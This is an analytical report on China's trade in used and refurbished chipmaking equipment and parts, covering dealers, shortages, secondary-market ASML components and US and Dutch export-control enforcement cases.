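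The prospectus cites estimates by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that Chinese sales of refurbished measuring and inspection machines grew from 340 million yuan in 2016 to 2.44 billion in 2020, about $350 million at the time. The 2020 figure was roughly a sixth of China's whole market for such machines. The consultancy expected sales to reach 8.21 billion yuan by 2025. That forecast deserves some caution, because companies seeking investors like to cite fast-growing markets. Measuring and inspection machines make up only about 13% of the equipment market, so if other types sell as well second-hand, the Chinese trade in refurbished machines is several times larger than these figures.

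Zhuohai, which the lawyers call the largest independent Chinese firm in the field, had 7.7% of its market in 2023. Most of the rest belongs to the refurbishing departments of original manufacturers such as KLA and Applied Materials. A Chinese factory that wants a refurbished machine of these types therefore usually buys it from a company that also sells new machines and has to screen its customers under US rules. This makes the used market look less like a grey market than its reputation suggests.

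Zhuohai refurbished 46 machines in 2024, down from 58 in 2022. Its Chinese competitors include Tushuang and Weigao, two Shanghai firms that work on lithography machines, and GMC, which refurbishes a wider range of equipment than Zhuohai. BIS put GMC and another company, Jicun, on the Entity List in September 2025.

The manufacturers' patents don't seem to prevent firms from refurbishing and reselling used machines. Under Chinese patent law, a patent holder that sells a machine cannot stop the buyer from using or reselling it. Zhuohai's lawyers argue that this principle also allows the firm's refurbishing, which they consider "repair" because it restores an existing machine. Building what amounts to a new machine out of old parts could infringe the patents.

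Zhuohai's prospectus describes its suppliers as well-known international chipmakers and traders. They probably included Micron, GlobalFoundries' Singapore company and Macquarie Finance Korea, part of a global financial group, which all appear in the prospectus's glossary. The named customers include Silan, Hua Hong and a China Resources factory, which all make many chips for cars, appliances and industry. Zhuohai's refurbished machines can handle chips down to the 28-nanometre generation, short of the US threshold for advanced logic chips.

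Several big customers appear only as letters, and so do the three largest suppliers in 2025, which provided 39% of purchases. Companies often withhold such names for commercial reasons, but without them outsiders cannot check whether any restricted factory is among the customers, or which chipmakers abroad supplied the machines.

The lawyers told regulators in 2024 that Zhuohai faced little risk from export controls. They said the US had not restricted Chinese purchases of retired machines. That claim is too broad, because US rules treat used and new machines alike. Their risk assessment is better supported for most of Zhuohai's known business, since factories that make older chips and are not on a US restricted list can usually buy such machines lawfully.

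Zhuohai's lawyers also argued that a ban would be impractical because retired machines are scattered around the world among owners who bought them years ago, and a government would need every owner to cooperate. This is a fair description of the enforcement problem, but Zhuohai wanted to reassure investors, and its own prospectus warns that supplier countries could restrict exports of retired machines and hurt its business.

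### The boom of 2020 to 2022

In September 2020 the US restricted equipment sales to SMIC, and in December it put the company on the Entity List. Early in 2021 Nikkei Asia reported that prices of used machines in Japan had risen 20% on average in a year, and that lithography machines had tripled in price. A dealer said machines that were almost worthless several years earlier were selling for 100 million yen, then about $940,000. Some Chinese buyers used the machines immediately, while others stored them for possible later use.

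Tom's Hardware's *China’s Buying Used Chip-Making Equipment to Skirt US Restrictions* and Thubron's *China turns to Japan for semiconductor equipment, avoiding US restrictions* both relay the same article, including a claim from a source at Mitsubishi UFJ Lease & Finance that "nearly 90%" of used machines appeared to be going to China. The source presumably meant machines sold in Japan, or perhaps only those the company dealt with. No published count supports the figure, and it can't be used as an estimate for the world market.

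Both headlines also suggest that buying used machines was a way around American rules. This was lawful for Japanese-made machines because Japan did not yet control most chipmaking equipment. A dealer in Tokyo could generally sell a used Japanese etching machine even to SMIC, but after December 2020 the dealer needed a US licence to sell SMIC an American machine. The reports don't include figures for how many machines of each kind went to restricted buyers.

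Prices were still climbing in April 2022, when Nikkei Asia reported that used lithography machines had doubled in price over two years. The Mitsubishi leasing company, by then merged with a rival and renamed Mitsubishi HC Capital, said that some items had quintupled. Taken literally, a tripling by early 2021 and a doubling by 2022 would mean that lithography prices had fallen by a third during a boom. The sources were probably thinking of different machines. The figures are good evidence that prices rose steeply, but they don't establish the size of the increase.

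By then a worldwide chip shortage explained much of the demand. Chinese companies were building production lines for car and appliance chips, and sometimes bought whole power-chip lines at once. Used machines that handle 200 mm wafers were the scarcest. Many were over 20 years old, and some sold for as much as they had cost new. One prominent chipmaker told Nikkei it would have preferred new machines but couldn't wait for them. Export controls had little to do with this, since neither the machines nor most of the factories were restricted.

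### Why Samsung and SK Hynix stopped selling

In March 2024 the Financial Times, citing three used-equipment traders, reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had been keeping their old machines in warehouses since 2022, when the US introduced its broad controls on chipmaking equipment for China. One source said the companies worried that machines would reach China and cause trouble with Washington. Another said some Chinese buyers were reselling equipment to Russia, which meant Western sanctions could apply.

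Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Hynix Halt Sales of Used Semiconductor Equipment... US Awareness* reports that the companies preferred to store thousands of machines that still had value rather than scrap them. It quotes Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS as saying South Korea knew that relations with the US would suffer if its old machines turned up at SMIC or YMTC.

The companies never confirmed the halt publicly. Park Eun-jee reports in *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China* that Samsung said it followed US export rules and SK Hynix declined to comment. Her article describes a halt in sales to Chinese buyers only, while the other accounts describe a halt in all second-hand sales. The wider version makes more sense, because a chipmaker that sells mixed packages to dealers can't easily keep some machines out of China.

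The halt went further than the law required. Many of the stored machines were probably too old to need a licence for an ordinary Chinese factory, and Park notes that the US government had not specifically told recipients of its chip subsidies whether to sell used equipment. Both companies depended on US waivers to keep equipping their own factories in China, so they had much more to lose from an embarrassing case than to gain from selling old machines.

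The effect on Chinese buyers is hard to measure. The share of Zhuohai's machines that came from Asia fell from 82% in 2022 to 73% in the first nine months of 2023, and the number it refurbished dropped, which would fit a loss of Korean supply. But Zhuohai's supply did not collapse, so other chipmakers evidently kept selling. Its average selling price kept rising, partly because it was selling better models.

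### The shortage of 2026

The AI investment boom then gave chipmakers a commercial reason to keep their old equipment. In August, the ETNews article *“신규도 중고도 없다”* ("Neither new nor used"; Kim, 2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were increasingly reusing machines they would once have sold. Some go to lines for older chips and others to advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. As a result, fewer machines reach dealers, and new factories in India and Vietnam compete with Chinese factories for them.

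New machines are scarce too. *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools before equipment lead times hit one year* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that delivery times for important machines had as much as doubled, and Kim put them at more than a year. In November, *반도체 장비, 3년뒤 계약까지 줄섰다* (Kwon, 2026) reported that toolmakers were negotiating contracts for machines to be delivered three years later. They normally sign such contracts one or two years before delivery. Toolmakers are expanding, but factories and clean rooms take time to build, and some of the chips that go into the machines are in short supply because data centres get them first.

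The evidence for this shortage is better than the evidence for the 2021 boom, because it comes from chipmakers' and toolmakers' behaviour as well as from dealers, and several reporters describe the same delays. Price data are still poor. SurplusGLOBAL held the first online auction on its website in the spring, with more than 40 bidders from countries including China, Singapore and the United States. The company claims the auction raised selling prices by about 70% (SurplusGLOBAL, 2026). But the equipment was for packaging and testing finished chips, and the company was advertising its new auction service, so the figure is weak evidence of prices for used scanners or etching machines.

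Chinese chipmakers have long used second-hand machines to make up for limits on new foreign ones, as Kim notes, so the shortage hurts them more than most. It also helps Chinese toolmakers, because a factory that can find neither a new nor a used foreign machine has more reason to try a local one, even if it performs less well. By September, Chinese-made equipment accounted for about 23% of what the country's chipmakers spent on new machines but 35% of installed machines, according to ijiwei figures in Lee (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. The share of spending is probably lower because Chinese machines are cheaper.

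### Auctions and resale within China

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), an investigation into a secret Chinese lithography project, cites people who said that international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment. A bank can own a machine that it leased to a chipmaker, or take one pledged as security for a loan if the chipmaker defaults. It has no use for the machine, so it sells it to recover its money.

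Reuters also reviewed listings on Alibaba Auction, an online platform, and found that sellers in China had auctioned older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. This is some of the firmest evidence of the trade because the listings were public, but they don't show that a restricted factory bought anything. "Older" could mean a PAS 5500, which any factory may own, or an early immersion scanner, which is useful for more advanced chips, and the legal rules for the two differ greatly.

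The same investigation reports that networks of intermediary companies sometimes hide the real buyer, and that engineers salvaged parts from older ASML machines for the secret project. An auctioneer who checks only the winning bidder's name would see little difference between such an intermediary and a trader buying for an ordinary factory.

Sales between Chinese factories are the least visible part of the market. They do not appear in customs figures, and even where US rules require a licence, BIS can enforce them only if it learns that the machine has moved. In 2024, Zhuohai's lawyers said the company could buy retired machines from Chinese chipmakers if it could no longer get them from abroad.

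This domestic supply is likely to grow, because Chinese chipmakers that modernise or fail will retire some of the many machines they have imported in recent years. For a restricted factory, a well-kept foreign machine already in China may become easier to get than one in a warehouse in South Korea.

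## What insiders have told journalists about parts in restricted factories

Most public knowledge of what happens inside China's restricted factories comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. These sources may know things that no customs record shows, but outsiders can't judge how much they saw. How far outsiders can trust these accounts therefore depends largely on what else the reporters could check and how the companies replied.

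### Better parts for older ASML scanners

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese factories making advanced chips had improved the performance of their older ASML immersion scanners. It cited "people familiar with the matter", according to *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines*, a news brief from OODA Loop. Many of these factories rely on ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:1980i to make 7-nanometre chips.

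According to the technology site Fudzilla, the sources said the factories had bought better wafer stages, lenses and sensors on the secondary market, and that this had helped raise AI chip output. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* adds that some of the parts came from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, fitted and calibrated the parts without ASML's staff.

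If the sources are right, most of these jobs were upgrades. ASML is reportedly allowed to do upgrades only within very narrow limits, which don't apply to independent engineers. Some of the jobs may have been repairs to worn scanners.

The scale of the work is unclear because the retellings don't include the number of scanners the engineers worked on or how much more accurate these became. SMIC and Huawei both make 7-nanometre chips on older ASML machines, but Fudzilla notes that it is uncertain whether both obtained the full set of parts. Output could also have risen because the factories installed more machines or learned to make fewer faulty chips, so the upgrades may explain much of the increase or very little.

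None of the three retellings includes a reply from ASML, and later coverage supports the story less than it seems to. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware attributed the story to the Financial Times and wrote that the upgrades had been going on for about a year. In July 2026, in Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, the same writer stated as fact that the factories had spent two years on the upgrades, but gave no new source.

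Some of the upgrades may be legal, even though OODA Loop says they "bypass global export controls". A stage for the NXT:1980i needs a Dutch licence to leave the Netherlands, but one taken from a scanner dismantled in South Korea or China probably doesn't. US rules may still apply if the buyer is a restricted factory. Without knowing where each part came from, nobody can say how many of the purchases were lawful, how many used a legal gap and how many were diversion.

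### Why a better wafer stage matters for 7-nanometre chips

An immersion scanner can print the details of a 28-nanometre chip in a single exposure. To print finer details, a factory has to split the pattern between several exposures, a method called multipatterning. In the simplest version, the scanner prints every second line, then prints the missing lines in the gaps. If the second set lands 3 nanometres to one side, one gap is 3 nanometres too wide and the next 3 nanometres too narrow. Neighbouring lines may then touch, which can ruin the chip.

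The alignment errors of the two exposures combine. If the scanner typically misaligns each exposure with the layer below by 2 nanometres, and the two errors are independent, the typical error between the two sets of lines is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 nanometres. If better parts cut each error to 1.5 nanometres, the combined error falls to about 2.1. These figures are illustrative but about the right size for the NXT:1980i, whose overlay falls between the two Dutch thresholds of 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres.

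More refined methods use deposited films to set the distance between the lines, which avoids this error. But the factory needs further exposures to cut the lines in the right places, so overlay still matters.

The sensors, stage and lens that the Financial Times mentioned all affect overlay, which is how accurately the layers of a chip line up. Sensors locate the stage and the marks on the wafer, and the stage must not vibrate or warm up enough to shift the wafer. Every lens distorts the image slightly, so if a factory prints two layers on scanners with different distortions, the patterns won't quite match even if the wafer is perfectly placed both times.

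A faster stage also makes up for some of the time that multipatterning adds. A scanner that processes 275 wafers an hour finishes fewer than 92 an hour if a layer needs three exposures.

In *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, ASML recommends a later version of the scanner for "mid-critical" layers, which lie just above the most sensitive transistor layers. Chinese factories that can't buy newer scanners have to use this scanner family for more demanding work, so small gains in precision are worth more to them than to a factory that has EUV machines. Tom's Hardware notes that even with better parts, making 7-nanometre chips this way is slower and more expensive than with EUV, and usually produces more faulty chips.

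### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Second-hand parts can also go into a new machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had finished building a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced EUV machines are about the size of a school bus.

The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Even that may be optimistic, since ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and the first commercially available chips made with EUV followed only in 2019. However, the Chinese team knows that the technology works and includes people who helped to develop it.

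In the main account, two people with knowledge of the project said the team had salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. One of them and another source said the prototype also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, the two Japanese makers of lithography machines.

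Reuters doesn't say which components these were. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the older machines were probably DUV models. Glass absorbs EUV light, so an EUV machine needs mirrors and can't use a DUV machine's lens. Stages, sensors and electronics are more likely. This would fit the sources' account that optics were the prototype's main weakness, because the team had struggled to get anything like the systems Zeiss makes for ASML.

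Some of the second-hand parts may never have gone into the prototype. According to the sources, about 100 recent graduates, each filmed by a separate camera, take apart and reassemble components of both EUV and DUV machines to work out how to copy them. Even a single broken part could be useful to such a team.

Reuters checked parts of the story against documents. Government policy papers confirmed that China was offering foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Patent filings showed that a team led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. These documents and the listings of auctioned ASML equipment make the account more believable, but none of them shows that a particular foreign part is in the prototype.

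The companies neither confirmed nor denied Reuters' account. ASML said it made sense that others would want to copy its technology, but that this was "no small feat". Zeiss and Nikon declined to comment, Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who now works at the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought such a machine was technically feasible. He said progress would be meaningful if the light source was powerful and reliable enough and didn't cause too much contamination. Reuters gives no measurements of the light source's power, reliability or contamination.

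The use of "export-restricted" components doesn't prove that someone exported them illegally. In *Can China build its own ASML?*, a supply chain executive told Nikkei that most Chinese production lines still use ASML or Nikon machines, including older models. Japan's main controls on chipmaking equipment date only from July 2023, so a component from a Nikon machine sold to China before then may well have left Japan lawfully. If an intermediary bought a controlled part abroad and lied about who would use it, that was diversion. The practice described by the Reuters sources could include such cases, but the Reuters article doesn't identify a shipment or an intermediary.

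### ASML parts for a military research institute

The Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025) relied less on insiders. On 9 December it reported that in 2024 ASML had sold a part to the 24th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned group that supplies the Chinese military. *Leading Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sales Linked to Chinese Military* (Sterling, 2025) reported that the programme based its findings at least partly on Chinese import and export data. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* reported that the institute, in Chongqing, says in its own brochures that it has China's only national laboratory for military chips.

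Nieuwsuur named four other ASML customers in 2024. Three were the chipmakers SiEn in Qingdao, SMIC's subsidiary SMBC, and GTA Semiconductor, which belongs to another state-owned military-industrial group. The fourth was the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy, which received a DUV machine on 5 February 2024. The academy studies quantum sensing, a very precise way of measuring that could help detect submarines.

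Nieuwsuur published its correspondence with ASML and the Dutch foreign ministry. ASML refused to discuss customers, but wrote that the list of shipments contained "older, generic" parts and materials that did not need an export licence. That description doesn't seem to fit the DUV machine, which was probably one of the five shipments Nieuwsuur had asked about. ASML told Reuters it could not confirm the report.

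That machine may not have needed a licence either. In February 2024 the Dutch rules covered only the more accurate immersion scanners, and many DUV machines are older or simpler than those. In a letter to the ministry, Nieuwsuur assumed that the ministry must have approved the sale because DUV machines are controlled. According to Techzine, Nieuwsuur could not find out which type of machine the academy had received or whether ASML had needed permission.

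The ministry would not discuss individual companies but explained how such a sale could be legal. It said the export controls don't cover some parts that a lithography machine needs to work. These may be less advanced parts that are easy to buy worldwide, so controlling them would achieve little.

The EU's arms embargo on China doesn't close this gap. Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, exporting unlisted goods to a military buyer can require a licence, but only if the destination is under a legally binding arms embargo. The embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, and the ministry confirmed that it doesn't count. A Dutch exporter who suspects that an unlisted part will go to the Chinese military therefore doesn't have to report it, unless there are signs of a link to weapons of mass destruction. The ministry said companies often report such cases anyway. The government can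 also require a licence for a particular transaction, but won't say how often it has.

The ministry calls supplies to the Chinese defence industry "undesirable", but on the available evidence the sale to the CETC institute was lawful. The sale is one of the clearest published examples of a legal gap for parts, because the responsible government confirmed the gap.

The part's importance is disputed. Nieuwsuur told the ministry that the part was for setting up a chipmaking machine and that experts considered it crucial. Van der Lugt, a China specialist at the Leiden Asia Center, objects in *ASML deserved better* that the programme relied on four anonymous experts and never said what the parts were or which machines they were for. Van der Lugt also argues that customers can often get such parts on the secondary market if ASML withholds them.

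Her first objection is strong, because a part can be essential to a 25-year-old machine of little military value, and viewers could not tell whether this was such a case. But she goes too far in calling the report "recklessly thin", since Nieuwsuur named the customers and ASML did not deny the sales. If she is right about the secondary market, a Dutch licence requirement for these parts would not have kept them from the institute for long.

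Nieuwsuur's data also suggest that the chipmaker SiEn received ASML goods in 2024. BIS had approved none of the ASML licence applications for SiEn that the House Select Committee saw. If ASML is right that the goods needed no licence, SiEn could lawfully get some parts while American permission for other parts was pending.

### Whether an EUV machine reached China

On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that he was concerned the company's EUV technology might have reached China in violation of export restrictions. Shah, Dey and Peverieri, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, quote ASML as saying that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or "any component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

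This denial is broader than ASML's statement to Reuters six months earlier, which covered only complete EUV systems. But it still covers only what ASML itself shipped to China. It doesn't cover a part that another owner resold, one that a supplier sold separately, or one that fits both EUV and DUV machines. So ASML's denial and the Reuters account of second-hand parts in Shenzhen could both be true.

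A complete machine would be harder to move secretly than parts. ASML's most advanced EUV systems weigh 180 tons, and few companies own one. An owner would have had to dismantle the machine, ship it and explain its absence to ASML, whose engineers maintain these systems. This is possible, but someone would probably have noticed.

Sjoerdsma (2026), answering for the Dutch government in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, told parliament on 10 July that the authorities step in when there is cause for enforcement, and that there was none at the time. He would not say whether the US government had shared any evidence. In an internal memo prepared for him a week earlier, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the Bloomberg article as passing on "rumours".

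The memo doesn't say why officials considered them rumours, and the Dutch government would have some interest in playing the matter down. But the published accounts include no serial number, location or shipping record for the supposed machine. American officials may have classified information that justifies their concern. Until some of it becomes public, the presence of the EUV machine in China remains a suspicion, which the manufacturer disputes. The Shenzhen prototype is a separate story with better sourcing.

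### Foreign parts in China's own immersion machines

In late July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two people familiar with the situation in reporting that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, most of the components were Chinese, but some critical parts still came from Japan, and delays at local suppliers had held back production.

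The next day Potkin identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna in a Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. One unnamed source told her that Aishengna had taken over teams from the lithography start-up Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's established lithography toolmaker. Company and recruitment records showed that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, which supports part of this account. None of the Chinese companies responded.

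In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng expected to build 12 DUV machines by the end of the year. This could be a faster schedule for the same machines or a separate count. TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* notes that the two accounts also differ on who runs the project. The Financial Times described Yuliangsheng as a spin-off of the toolmaker SiCarrier that was building its own machine. It had earlier reported close ties between SiCarrier and Huawei, which denies any affiliation.

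Two people told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss replied that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders said Yuliangsheng could have obtained the lenses on the secondary market in China, which would fit both statements, but none of them is reported to have witnessed a purchase. TNW stresses that the report doesn't allege anything unlawful. A lens from a scanner that ASML lawfully delivered years ago may have changed hands inside China without breaking Dutch law, though American rules could apply if the buyer is a listed company.

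If Zeiss is right about its customers, this supply of lenses can't grow much, because each lens must have come from an ASML scanner or been intended for one. Twelve Chinese machines would need twelve such lenses, and taking one from a working scanner would disable a proven machine to build a less reliable one. Reusing lenses makes more sense if they come from broken or retired scanners, or if they are for a few prototypes while Chinese suppliers catch up. Huawei's venture capital arm and a fund it backs have invested in one such supplier, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

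The laser is the other main weakness, and some Chinese prototypes still depend on foreign light sources. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source is easy, but keeping it stable at such high power is difficult. The Beijing company RSLaser has reportedly supplied lasers for SMEE's older machines. TrendForce also cites a post on a Chinese finance site saying that SMEE's 28-nanometre immersion machine uses an RSLaser product and is in the final stage of customer testing. This would be very important if true, but the post is weak evidence.

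A Chinese machine with a foreign laser would still need foreign spare parts, starting with replacement laser chambers. It is unclear from the reports whether the Japanese parts in Aishengna's machines include lasers. If those parts are ordinary components, a Japanese company may be able to sell them lawfully even to a listed Chinese toolmaker, as it can with a pump.

Analysts broadly agree that the Chinese machines are real but far behind ASML's. ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. In September, UBS analysts compared Chinese lithography to ASML's position in 2004, TNW reports. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography China's most stubborn bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. SMIC and other chipmakers have bought Yuliangsheng's machines for testing, but they still rely on ASML scanners for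 production. Those scanners will need parts for as long as the Chinese machines can't replace them.

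## What official cases show about the route from supplier to restricted factory

Government notices, settlements and court papers name the companies, goods and dates that journalists' anonymous sources usually leave out, but some are stronger evidence than others. When someone pleads guilty, or a company admits the conduct in a settlement, an unlawful sale almost certainly took place. BIS puts a company on the Entity List when American officials believe it has done something wrong or might do so, but no court has tested their evidence.

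Most of the cases below concern cheap, ordinary goods. BIS's listing of two Chinese firms in September 2025 is the case most likely to involve used machines.

### GMC and Jicun

BIS added GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology (Shanghai) to the Entity List on 12 September 2025 for acquiring "U.S.-origin items for diversion to parties on the Entity List" (*Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025). BIS found that they had acquired American chipmaking equipment for two SMIC companies in Beijing, SMIC Beijing and SMIC North, "without the requisite license or authorization". Both SMIC companies have been on the list since December 2020.

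BIS didn't publish the type, age or value of the equipment, the sellers' names or the dates. The machines could have been new machines from a distributor or old machines from a factory that was closing. BIS's wording also doesn't establish whether SMIC received them, because a firm can acquire a machine for a customer without delivering it.

GMC's line of business makes it more likely that used machines were involved. SEMI lists GMC Semitech, one of the other names that BIS gives for the company, as a member under "Repair, Reclaim, Resale". In its member profile, GMC offers equipment, spare parts, consumable parts and repairs for machines from the American manufacturers Applied Materials, Novellus (a deposition toolmaker that Lam bought in 2012) and Nanometrics (which made measuring machines). Zhuohai's share prospectus also lists GMC among China's refurbishers.

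An undated page on a site called RiskLab describes a firm in GMC's home town as China's largest supplier of refurbished equipment, with more than 80 customers, including SMIC. The page does not name the firm at the top but calls it GMC at the end. It reads like the company's own advertising, so the ranking deserves little trust. Supplying SMIC would not necessarily break US law, since the goods might be outside US jurisdiction.

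Much less is public about Jicun's business. BIS gives Jicun and GMC the same street address in Wuxi, and another of Jicun's addresses seems to be in the business park where SEMI places GMC. The two firms are probably related or work closely together, though BIS doesn't describe them as affiliates. It is unclear whether Jicun refurbishes machines itself.

The legal standard for a listing is fairly low. BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from several departments adds companies by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. In the same notice, BIS listed four companies named NetForward only because they "pose a risk" of diverting goods. Its finding against GMC and Jicun is stronger because it concerns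 purchases that BIS believes they had already made, though it is an administrative finding and not a conviction.

The listing affects the two firms' lawful work too. If GMC repairs an old Applied Materials machine for a factory making car chips, it now needs a licence to buy American parts for the job, and BIS will normally refuse one. The notice doesn't impose a fine, and BIS would struggle to collect one from a Chinese company with no business in the United States.

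### Brushes, filters and flowmeters for SMIC

In early 2026, BIS settled with three companies over goods that had gone to listed Chinese chipmakers, mainly SMIC. None of the goods was on the US control list (BIS classifies such goods as "EAR99"), so the sales were unlawful only because of who the buyers were.

The clearest case involving consumable parts is that of Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian company that makes soft plastic brushes for cleaning wafers after etching. Between May 2021 and May 2024, Coastal sold $400,088 worth of brushes and related products to SMIC Beijing and SMIC North, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026). It used outside distributors but occasionally shipped directly to the factories. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) counts 18 violations, or about $22,000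 in sales per violation.

Both factories were already on the public list when these sales began, according to BIS's *Coastal PVA Technology, Inc. Proposed Charging Letter* (2026), but Coastal had no formal procedure for checking. When BIS inquired, a senior executive replied that the company hadn't known the sales were prohibited, according to Kharon (2026), a firm that researches sanctions risks. Coastal stopped selling to the two factories and admitted the conduct. BIS set a penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods, but suspended it for a year because the company had little ability to pay. Coastal will not have to pay if it commits no more violations in that time. It must also train its staff and audit its own exports.

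Solventum, a Minnesota health-care company that used to be part of 3M, had a licence to supply SMIC's subsidiary in southern China with membrane contactors, filtration devices that chip factories use. BIS then suspended part of the licence, but between December 2023 and January 2024 Solventum helped to supply the subsidiary with 87 contactors that needed a licence it no longer had, according to Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026). The charges were for aiding or abetting violations, so another company presumably took part in the sales.

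Hoodline (2026), a local news site that relays the Minnesota Star Tribune, adds that nine contactors went to another listed chipmaker, Ningbo Semiconductor International, in 2021. It puts the total value of the sales at roughly $1 million. Solventum admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $1.6 million. Contactors of this kind usually treat a factory's water supply, so they may not strictly count as spare parts for chipmaking machines.

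US rules can apply to goods already in China, as they did in the case of Exyte, the German engineering company that BIS fined $1.5 million in January 2026. From March 2021 to March 2022, its Shanghai affiliate used a local distributor to get 884 items from Chinese suppliers to SMIC Beijing. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) describes them as flowmeters, pressure transmitters, logic controllers and devices that protect equipment from dips in voltage. Together they were worth $2.85 million, an average of about $3,200 each. Exyte builds factories, so many of these items were probably for the factory building's own systems.

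These deliveries did not cross a border, so customs officers could not have stopped them. Under US rules, a "transfer" includes any change of user within a country, even if the item does not move. Exyte's affiliate knew the goods were for SMIC but, as BIS put it, "did not appreciate" that they needed a licence. BIS's *Exyte Management GmbH Order* attributes this to inadequate compliance controls. Exyte itself investigated the transfers and reported them to BIS, which helped keep the penalty well below the $5.7 million maximum. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), Exyte had to pay within 75 days to keep its US export privileges. The company builds factories around the world and could hardly operate without those privileges.

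These penalties probably did little to SMIC's production. It had already received the goods, and could probably buy similar ones lawfully from Japan.

### The wafer-cutting machine for GaStone

The best-documented case of deliberate concealment is older and concerns the DTX-150, a machine that scratches lines into a finished wafer and breaks it into separate chips. Dynatex International of Santa Rosa, California, made the machine. The real buyer was Chengdu GaStone Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in August 2014.

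Lin Chen, a Chinese citizen, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to causing an unlawful export. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting Semiconductor Manufacturing Machine*, she admitted that in December 2015 she and a co-defendant arranged the sale of a chipmaking machine in the name of Jiangsu Hantang International, a trading company in Nanjing. They named the trading company as the buyer to hide GaStone, which Chen knew could not receive the machine without a licence. The court scheduled her sentencing for January 2025.

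A grand jury indicted Chen in December 2020, but the indictment remained sealed until after her arrest in Chicago in 2024. Her co-defendant, Han Li, was believed to be in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme*. Prosecutors didn't give the machine's price in either announcement. The machine was probably new, since the pair bought it from the manufacturer, so the case is better evidence about intermediaries than about the used market.

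In 2021 Dynatex paid $469,060 to settle conspiracy allegations by BIS. According to BIS's account, quoted in Crowell & Moring (2021), Dynatex learned that GaStone's name should not appear on the shipping documents, but went ahead on the grounds that GaStone "was not their customer, but that of their distributor". By this account, the manufacturer knew who would get the machine, and the false name mainly deceived the US government.

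Dynatex also kept supplying CETC's 55th Research Institute after learning that it too was on the list. Dynatex needed a US licence for anything it sent to the 55th, unlike ASML, whose 2024 sale to CETC's 24th institute seems to have been lawful.

### How the cases came to light

Exyte reported itself, and Coastal's sales ended after BIS inquired. The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and BIS investigated the GaStone sale together. BIS hasn't published what led it to GMC and Jicun. In Solventum's case, BIS already had at least some interest in the customer, since it had suspended part of the licence.

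Mistakes probably make up so much of the evidence because a company that reports itself, or keeps honest invoices, is much easier to catch than one that lies about its customers. BIS is pursuing companies for flawed legal interpretations and weak compliance procedures as well as obvious evasion, according to a legal commentary on the 2026 cases (Mondaq, 2026). The cases don't show that most unlawful trade is accidental, because deliberate diversion could be rare or BIS could be missing most of it.

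The goods in the Coastal, Solventum and Exyte cases were worth a little over $4 million in total, over about three years. ASML alone earned more than €1 billion in China in 2024 from servicing, parts and upgrades, nearly all of it presumably lawful. Unlawful trade would hardly matter to a chipmaker of SMIC's size if it were as small as the detected cases, but nobody has published an estimate of the share that BIS detects, so these amounts don't show how large the trade is.

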